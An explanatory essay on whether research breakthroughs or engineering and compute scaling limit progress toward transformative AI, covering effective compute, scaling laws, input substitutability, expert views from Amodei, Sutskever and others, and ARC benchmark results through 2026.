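# Research or engineering: which limits progress toward transformative AI, and when effort counts most

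## What would it mean for research or engineering to be the bottleneck?

Artificial intelligence improves when people invent better methods or apply existing ones with more computing power, more data and more careful engineering. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large arrays of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the network does well on its examples. Companies have scaled up this approach year after year and got stronger systems each time. Some forecasters conclude that more of the same will lead to AI that transforms the world. Others think such AI depends on discoveries nobody has made. Which of them is right affects how soon such AI could arrive, what a company should buy this year, and whether someone who worries about safety does more good now or later.

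### Transformative AI

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

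- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could be a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly.

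Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, not by its resemblance to a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, is a stricter standard. A system that was excellent at a few sciences and very poor at much else could still be transformative. This matters for the dispute because an ability that AGI requires and current systems lack may be unnecessary for transformative AI.

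Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The scale of the change is easy to underrate. In the 2026 podcast interview *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (20VC, transcribed by Versolexis), the Google DeepMind co-founder estimated that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast, with the upheaval lasting a decade instead of a century.

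### From insight to routine work

Research and engineering, as used here, are two ends of a range. Research means finding methods that nobody yet knows, and people can't reliably predict how long that will take. Engineering means building, scaling up and refining what known methods describe, and people can roughly plan its cost and time.

Belief propagation is near the insight end. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proposed it in 1982 as a procedure for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts by passing messages between neighbours. A computer of the 1960s could have run it, so it is hard to believe that a bigger budget for machines or a team of excellent programmers would have brought it forward by much. But Robert Gallager had published essentially the same procedure in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted data, and nobody noticed the match until the 1990s.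 Some of what looks like pure insight consists of connecting things that different people already know.

Reproducing somebody else's result is near the routine end. Hassabis said in the 20VC interview that open-source developers usually need about six months to work out and re-implement the leading companies' ideas. They know the result is possible because a working system exists, and they can estimate when they will finish to within months rather than decades. Routine work can still be hard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes training a model on a very large amount of computing power as a sophisticated engineering challenge that takes talented researchers.

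Most daily work at an AI company, such as tuning a training recipe, falls somewhere between research and engineering. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation successive image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. A network learns in small steps, whose size is set by a learning rate that people lower as training goes on. The usual schedule lowered the rate in sudden tenfold drops, and many of the networks reached AlexNet's level immediately after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown replaced the drops with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency two to four times with no meaningful difference in the networks' final performance. The change needed no new theory, but nobody could have predicted the size of the gain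 from a project plan. Two more gains of this kind came from removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts both among the easy gains that the field has already used up.

People can disagree about whether a given advance counts as research or engineering. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go, combined self-play, a method of searching through possible moves, and a type of neural network suited to images. Game programmers had used each of these before. Some might call the combination a discovery, while others might call it very tasteful engineering that only looks like a breakthrough in hindsight. Someone who takes the second view will think transformative AI requires fewer "discoveries" than someone who takes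 the first, even if both expect the same work. A more useful test is whether someone could have estimated the work's budget and finishing date before it began.

### The inputs

Researchers are the obvious input, but they are hard to count. Economic models of research usually add everyone up into a single quantity of effort. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT language models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, headcount is a poor measure of research input where progress depends on insight, and becomes a better one as the work depends less on it.

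"Compute", the field's word for computing power, covers several inputs. Training compute is the calculation used in a model's final training. Experimental compute is the calculation researchers use to test ideas along the way. Hassabis called the cloud "our workbench" because a new idea needs a test at a reasonable scale, or it may not hold up in the main system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also separates out inference compute, which runs finished models, because these models now do some of the research. The same chips can often serve all of these uses, so a company can have plenty of compute for one use and too little for another.

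The network learns from data. Cunningham and colleagues treat a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck on ability, separate from any lack of chips or ideas.

Money and calendar time differ from the other inputs. Money helps only once it is spent on people, chips or data, and some of these take much longer to get than others. Calendar time matters because a leading model takes months to train, and when researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next, a bigger budget shortens the wait only so much.

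### Effective compute and scaling laws

Better methods and more chips can have the same result, so it helps to have a single measure for both. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If last year's methods needed 100 units and this year's need 50, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

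effective compute = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Hernandez and Brown supply an early example. The compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over the same years, which means that better methods contributed a factor of 25. On this measure a team that halves the calculation a model needs has done as much as a team that doubles the number of chips.

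A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates what goes into training, such as compute and data, to how well the model performs. By Hernandez and Brown's account, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text follows a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude. The formula is error = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by another 11 percent. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published the version that is still standard, known as Chinchilla, which includes data as well as compute. Something similar seems to hold for ability more broadly. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure which implies that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about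 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Each step of progress therefore takes several times as much compute as the last, but a company can predict roughly how much it will gain, which makes scaling look like engineering.

Effective compute is a simplification, and its limitations bear on the dispute. Epoch AI uses the measure in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, and acknowledges in its documentation that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how an improvement may work differently at different scales. The second problem is serious. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on the scale at which developers use them, and that improvements which help equally at every scale account for only a minor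 share. If that's right, A and T are not really separate factors, because part of what the formula attributes to ideas would have been worth little without the chips.

There is also progress that the measure can't see. Efficiency is a comparison: the new method reaches the old ability with less. When a new method makes possible something that the old one had never done, there is no old cost to compare with, unless someone extrapolates. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. For anyone who believes that transformative AI needs a discovery, this is the part that counts. (Tadepalli, confusingly, uses "effective compute" for something else, the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply.)

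### Three separate questions

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most, or without which increases in the others achieve little. People who say that research, or compute, is "the bottleneck" may be answering any of these:

- Does transformative AI require an idea that nobody has had yet?
- Which input would yield the most today, if developers had a little more of it?
- Which input can money buy quickly?

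Hassabis's remarks in 2026 show how much answers about the bottleneck can differ. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". Current systems mostly stop learning when their training ends, and nobody has worked out how to add new knowledge to them afterwards. In the 20VC interview in April he listed this among several missing abilities and put the chance that AGI still needs breakthroughs at about 50/50. Yet when the interviewer asked about the biggest bottlenecks, he said compute was "the big one".

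There's no contradiction in that. Suppose someone firmer than Hassabis is certain that transformative AI needs continual learning and that continual learning needs a real discovery. This person runs a laboratory with forty promising ideas waiting to be tested and only enough chips to test five. Another researcher would add a forty-first idea, while more chips would let the laboratory test the ideas it already has, which may well include the missing method. So this person can believe that transformative AI requires research and still think the laboratory should buy more compute next.

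The position assumes that people will find the missing idea through experiments. That is often how it happens in AI, but belief propagation came from a person's insight instead. A laboratory missing that kind of idea could run every experiment in its queue and be no closer to finding it.

Someone could just as coherently think that known methods are sufficient and still want to hire researchers before buying chips, because a small team that doubles algorithmic efficiency costs less than a second data centre.

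Some inputs are hard to buy quickly, even with enough money. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported that shortages of components, especially high-bandwidth memory, were limiting how fast companies could scale. Hassabis expected the shortage to move from memory chips to "something else tomorrow". Epoch AI includes this friction in GATE as an adjustment cost, a penalty for expanding the stock of chips quickly. Hiring can be limited in a similar way. A company with enough money can find a hundred competent programmers in a few months, but it may not find one researcher like Alec Radford at any price.

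These last two questions are connected, because companies buy whatever useful inputs are available until another unit is no longer worth its price. The inputs for which an extra unit stays very valuable will therefore tend to be the ones companies can't buy quickly.

### How easily one input replaces another

Whether a shortage of one input limits overall progress depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is near zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and when it is above one, they replace each other readily.

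Take two inputs, compute (K) and labour (L), that start at 1 and carry equal weight. A standard formula for output is

output = (½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula itself breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 the output approaches the square root of K × L. Now hold compute at 1 and raise only labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice the labour | Output with ten times the labour |
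|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 |

In the row for 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 divided by (½ + ½/L). With L at 2, that is 1/0.75, or 1.33. With L at 10, it is 1/0.55, or 1.82. More labour shrinks the ½/L, but the other ½ belongs to compute and doesn't change, so no amount of labour can raise output above 2.

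Any elasticity below one puts a ceiling of this kind on output, but the ceiling may be high. In this example it is 2 when the elasticity is 0.5 and 512 when the elasticity is 0.9, so an elasticity below one doesn't by itself mean that the shortage will limit output soon.

The table also shows that small increases in labour reveal little about the effect of large ones. In every row except fixed proportions, doubling labour multiplies output by between 1.33 and 1.5, and 1 percent more labour raises output by about half a percent. The differences between these rows become large only at ten times the labour. A research manager's experience of adding a few people to a team is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems multiplied the research workforce.

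Nobody knows which row applies to AI research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of one between compute and scientists, while *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how one measures compute.

The same arithmetic explains why the answer matters for when effort is worth most. With an elasticity of 0.5 and both labour and compute at 1, one more unit of labour adds 0.33 to output. When labour is at 10 and compute is still at 1, one more unit of labour adds 0.015, and one more unit of compute adds a hundred times that. A year of a researcher's work can therefore be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the supply of other inputs at the time. If chips are scarce now and will be plentiful in three years, research labour will be worth more then. If the bottleneck is a missing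 idea, chips accumulate until somebody finds it, and progress can then jump on a date nobody could have planned for. Waiting is risky in that case, because the search may take far longer than the time left for it. People working on safety face a similar choice. If engineering is enough, they can study the methods that transformative AI will use and make a rough guess at the schedule. If it isn't, they may have more time, but some of what they learn about today's systems may not apply to later ones.

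## Is scaling up known methods enough?

According to the scaling hypothesis, a fairly simple learning system keeps getting more capable as developers give it more compute and data, with no obvious stopping point short of human ability. People who accept this expect the remaining work to be mostly engineering. The idea comes largely from the history of AI, in which simple methods that could use a lot of computation have repeatedly outperformed more sophisticated methods that couldn't.

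### "The Bitter Lesson" and the bet on scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), based an argument on that history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) traces the pattern through four fields. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

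Sutton argues that researchers treat computing power as fixed because it changes little during one project. On that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation gets exponentially cheaper, so a few years later a general method that can use more of it overtakes the specialised one. Sutton named search and learning as two families of method that seem to scale without limit.

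This supports scaling in general better than it supports scaling today's methods. Researchers had to invent the statistical speech models and the networks that won, and Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method to look for. He wanted AI systems to make discoveries as people do, not to have people's discoveries built in. A language model trained on most of what people have written arguably starts with many of those discoveries built in.

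Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar view at OpenAI. He described it in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought that seven things matter and that other cleverness matters little. His 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", listed the seven: the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers in the network stable.

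OpenAI's early language models seemed to bear this out. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a much broader collection of web pages. Amodei recalls giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of regression that nobody had taught it. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues then turned the hunch into a forecast. Several of them left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

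In the 2022 Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, and that model size and text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. A smaller model trained on more text could outperform a larger one trained with the same compute. So a company could waste a lot of compute by scaling up in the wrong proportions.

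### What its defenders claim now

Amodei told Patel that he still holds the 2017 hypothesis and has seen little that conflicts with it. He gave a 90 percent chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and guessed it would come far sooner. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that such AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for only another year or two.

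Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that TIME quoted in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But in 2026 Altman told Forbes, as quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. His colleague Greg Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the debate about how far text models can go is settled, and that they will reach AGI.

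These people see results that their companies don't publish, but they also need investors to pay for the chips. The view also has defenders outside the laboratories. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*, noted that almost every leading model released in 2026 still uses the Transformer, the network design that language models have used since GPT-1. The improvements came mostly from what surrounds it, such as better data, reinforcement learning and tools. Rodriguez was answering Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the field has returned to an age of research. Rodriguez concluded that much of today's research is engineering at industrial scale.

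### What scaling up consists of

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides building a leading model into research and engineering, and describes engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. The infrastructure is a cluster of thousands of chips that work on one model and constantly exchange results. Engineers have to keep the chips busy and recover quickly when some fail. Others write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on each chip. A faster kernel gets more training out of the same hardware.

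The Chinese company DeepSeek did a lot of this kind of work on its V3 model. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) described its innovations as genuine and mostly about engineering efficiency. One was a better way to manage the intermediate results that a model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier text. DeepSeek also pushed further with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text.

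Data pipelines collect text, remove duplicates and junk, and set the proportions of code, books and web pages. Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are practice tasks with some way of scoring the result. An environment might be a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed. The model tries many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Some companies now specialize in building such environments for office software and websites.

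Before a large run, teams try out their choices on small ones. Suppose a team is comparing two training recipes, and fits a curve to the error of each at three small scales:

| Compute (units) | Error, recipe A | Error, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.19 | 2.26 |

In these invented figures, each tenfold increase in compute cuts recipe A's error by 10 percent and recipe B's by 8 percent. B has the lower error in the two smallest tests but the higher error in the larger run that matters, so a team that stopped testing at 10 units of compute would choose B.

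Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works out "how to turn compute into smarter models", as its leader, Ted Moskovitz, put it in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026). He said that controlled experiments are hard because too many things change at once, and that the most valuable skill is knowing what you can and can't conclude from an experiment. The team weighs the resources needed to answer each question against how useful the answer is likely to be, and passes the findings that hold up to the people who plan the large runs. Much of "just scaling" is therefore measurement, done to reduce uncertainty before the company commits money to a large run.

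Amodei's DeepSeek essay helps explain why so much experimental work can still feel like engineering. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", changes that give the same result for less compute. Gains of about 1.2 times are frequent, doublings are less common, and tenfold gains are rare. Eight gains of 1.2 times multiply to 4.3, close to the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei guessed the field was achieving. A laboratory that tests hundreds of changes can plan on eight small gains without knowing which changes will produce them, but it can't plan on a tenfold gain.

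### Does ability rise predictably?

The argument that scale is enough has three premises:

- Ability rises predictably with effective compute.
- Developers can buy more effective compute.
- Transformative AI requires no ability that this process fails to produce.

The evidence for a predictable rise is good, though the published scaling laws mostly describe error in predicting text. In Amodei's illustration of how ability rises, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase brings an equal gain, as on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the laws predict an exponential increase in capabilities with computing power, a much stronger claim than his illustration.

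Critics have long objected that a model can get better at predicting text without getting more useful. *AI指數級成長？* (林, 2026) recounts the psychologist Gary Marcus's 2022 argument that deep learning might already be nearing diminishing returns. Marcus cited research on GPT-3 that found problems with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense as models grew. His forecast has done badly. According to Amodei, models that could hardly write one sensible line of code in 2022 were writing most of the leading AI companies' software four years later. Demand grew too, with Anthropic's revenue rising from about $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion.

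A weaker version of the objection holds up better. Amodei himself called the scaling curve a crude average that hides differences between models, so developers can't use it to predict when a particular ability will arrive. Patel asked him where all the new software was, if AI wrote 90 percent of the code at some companies. Amodei agreed that counting lines is a very weak test and said that large firms take time to adopt even a tool that works, because of legal reviews, security permissions and old systems. That may well be right, but transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, and a scaling law for ability doesn't predict how long those effects take.

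### Can developers buy what scaling needs?

Companies can buy training compute. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that even a slight miscalculation in such purchases could ruin the company. Whether chips, power and finance will last is a separate question. Algorithmic efficiency, the other component of effective compute, is harder to buy, because a company has to pay people to look for improvements without knowing whether they will find any.

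Text is a more awkward limit, because people have written only so much of it. The compute for a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it reads. If N and D grow in equal proportion, as Chinchilla recommends, each grows with the square root of C. A hundred times the compute then calls for ten times the text, so a developer who already uses a tenth of all the usable text can follow the recipe for only one more hundredfold increase.

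After that, making the model bigger helps less and less. The Chinchilla formula has the shape

error = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where E is the error that no model can remove and the other letters are positive constants. With D stuck, the last term stays the same however large N becomes. It acts as a floor under the error, much as a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve.

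The usual reply is that reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own training material, as Go programs did by playing against themselves. Amodei told Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. If that continues, companies can use chips to produce some of their training data. Patel cautioned that no scaling law for reinforcement learning is publicly known, so outsiders can't check this trend as they can for text prediction.

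He also put to Amodei an objection that he loosely attributed to Sutton, whom he described as a sceptic about language models. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need purpose-built environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so companies may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed it was puzzling that models read trillions of tokens when no person hears trillions of words, but he guessed that this doesn't matter. He argued that people start with brains that evolution has shaped, while a model starts from random numbers, so its training also has to supply some of what evolution gave people. He added that the environments are meant to be varied enough for the model to generalise, as broad web text was for GPT-2, and not to cover every skill.

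The comparison with evolution explains how the current approach could be right even though models need so much data, but it isn't evidence that the approach is right. The reply to the concern about a text shortage is strong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker in fields where it can't.

### Does anything lie off the curve?

Because developers turned to reinforcement learning, critics can also complain that defenders of scaling take credit for new methods. By Amodei's own account, developers mainly scaled up training on internet text from 2020 to 2023. In 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and results in mathematics and coding jumped. At first, raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains. Those gains came from adopting a new method, and scaling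 up the old one had not produced them. If every new method counts as scaling once it works, the scaling hypothesis amounts to little more than a belief that progress will continue.

Amodei can answer that his 2017 list already included reinforcement learning, which OpenAI and DeepMind were then scaling up in games. The new method also spread fast. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had essentially replicated the approach by January 2025. But Amodei's list also has room for "quality and distribution of data" and any objective that scales, so nearly every improvement fits it. If work counts as engineering when someone could have estimated its budget and finishing date in advance, DeepSeek's replication was engineering and OpenAI's original work was at least partly research. 林 also reports that Anthropic, in the documentation for its Mythos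 model, credited the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic was contrasting human research with help from AI, not with compute, but its account gives little reason to think that people had run out of things to discover.

So the claim that known methods were enough in 2020 is false. The defensible version, which is closer to Altman's, is that laboratories find medium-sized improvements often enough for progress to look steady from outside. That version would be wrong if transformative AI needed one large discovery that nobody made.

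Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody has a quick, trustworthy way to score these tasks. He is almost certain that there is a path to AI that can do them, because Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over from checkable tasks to others. Patel wondered why, in that case, he kept stressing the distinction between the two kinds of task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also includes a future in which progress stalls, perhaps because scaling doesn't easily teach research judgement, according to the newsletter The Capitalist's Conscience.

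Reliability may be another problem that scaling won't solve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone could solve it. AI agents have since become much more capable. Anthropic reports that the evaluator METR found Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours. But METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, and that success rate is too low for tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan said he would change his mind if an agent could reliably do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his mind if skills learned in games and simulations transferred well to open-ended work. Without such transfer, he expects AI systems to learn many jobs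 only by doing them inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and learning can go no faster than the work itself.

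## Are there research problems that scale will not solve?

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper and was chief scientist at OpenAI while it was betting on scale, so his doubts about scaling carry some weight. He set them out in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. By his account, AI researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying things out and looking for interesting results, then spent roughly 2020 to 2025 scaling. He says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

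The recipe of the scaling years was pre-training, in which a network learns to predict a huge body of text. Sutskever said companies loved it because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the text is finite, and the computers are already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do, though it would certainly help. After many people took him to be announcing the end of scaling, he clarified on X that current methods will keep improving without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing, as The Decoder reported in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

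Sutskever told Patel that AI companies could earn "stupendous revenue" and still not have a system that learns as well as a person. He expects such a system in 5 to 20 years, and he doesn't predict that benchmark scores will flatten. He has a stake in the answer, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue ideas that he declined to describe.

Sutskever thinks today's models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

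Amodei's answer to this kind of complaint is that evolution gave people a head start, which a model's training has to make up. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors practised for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. If people still learn them quickly and robustly, he argues, they probably have a better way of learning. The argument is good but not decisive, since evolution could have supplied general abilities that people also use for mathematics. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case part of the gap between people and models would be a difference in compute.

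### Who else thinks something is missing

Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" is a founding text for believers in scale, told Patel in 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas real learning comes from acting and seeing what happens. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, argues that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence because a system also needs a model of the physical world to plan with. Hassabis is less sure, giving even odds that AGI needs further breakthroughs. Sutton and LeCun disagree about what is missing, which should make us less confident in any particular answer.

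*Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed a larger sample. Of its 475 respondents, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, as van der Weij noted on the forum LessWrong. About 67 percent of respondents worked in universities and 19 percent in companies. The Decoder reports that 53 percent were from North America.

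That is a big majority, but people with very different views could have chosen "unlikely", from someone who expects AGI to need two modest improvements to someone who expects fifty years of work. It is unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning for long reasoning, which was only months old when the panel was working. Most respondents also had no access to the leading companies' internal results. The survey shows that in early 2025 many researchers expected a gap, but it did not measure the gap's size.

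### The problems people name

**Continual learning** would let a model start a job knowing little about the firm and be much better at it after six months, without forgetting its other skills. Sutskever thinks people depend on this so heavily that a human being is not an AGI. He imagines releasing a system like a very bright 15-year-old, which then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. In late 2026 models got part of the way by keeping notes. Software around the model saved its earlier reasoning, condensed it when it grew too long and supplied it again at the next step, while the network itself stayed the same. Nobody knows how far this can go. Notes are useful, but people can't learn some skills, such as playing the violin, from notes alone.

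**Learning from few examples** has improved unevenly. Sutskever cited LeCun's point that young people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. A full solution would let a network reach today's ability from about as much language as a person encounters. Training still takes trillions of words. Within a single task, though, the best models can now learn very quickly, and on some unfamiliar puzzle games they need fewer moves than people do.

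**Generalisation** would be evident if training a model in one field improved its judgement in fields it had not been trained in. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI reasoning tests, argued in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models do well when the underlying model already knows the subject and something can check its answers exactly. It claimed that human reasoning isn't tied to subject knowledge in this way. That somewhat overstates human ability, since few people reason well about contract law without having studied it. But the practical worry is fair, because if each new field needs its own data and automatic checker, companies will automate the fields that repay the expense and leave the others.

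**Hierarchical planning** means planning at several levels of detail. Someone moving abroad plans visas over months and packing over minutes, and changes the larger plan when a small step fails. A system that solved this problem would do the same over long periods in messy surroundings. In early 2025 the AAAI panel still listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of AI systems. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when it could run its own code, was building planning tools for unfamiliar games. In one maze game it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. For transformative AI, it hardly matters that the model wrote a planner instead of planning inside the network. It is less clear whether this approach works where the rules keep changing.

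**Reliability** matters more as tasks get longer. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. To solve this, models would need to make very few errors or reliably notice and repair their mistakes. In 2025 Sutskever described a model that fixed one bug by introducing another, then fixed the second by bringing back the first. The complaint had shifted a year later, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

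Not every improvement on such a list would be the missing discovery. Patel and Sutskever discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Much reinforcement learning for reasoning scores the model only after it has produced a complete answer, so a bad idea at step 1,000 may not be penalised until much later. A good value function would speed up learning a great deal, but Sutskever thinks a model could learn the same things without one, just more slowly. A value function is therefore a gain in efficiency, which a company could in principle replace with more chips. His claim about generalisation is stronger, because he doesn't think more chips would be enough.

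### The ARC tests

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure a missing ability directly. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

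For five years, developers made their pre-trained models vastly larger, and the models still did badly on the test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest models did badly in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first. Progress came from methods that let a system adapt while it works on a puzzle. In the 2024 competition, entrants reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which briefly adjusts the network on the puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress by reasoning at length before answering. This is strong evidence for Sutskever's side, because the ability came from new methods after years of scaling alone had failed to produce it.

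Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. That May they reported that o3 scored 3 percent. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025), and ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026. Practice may explain some of the rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize found a hint of such practice when Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' numbers by the correct colours, although its instructions mentioned neither colours nor the test's name.

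ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so trying everything until something works earns a low score. People can solve all the games, though OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public ones. The best AI model scored about half a percent at launch, and eight months later one scored 100 percent.

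| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

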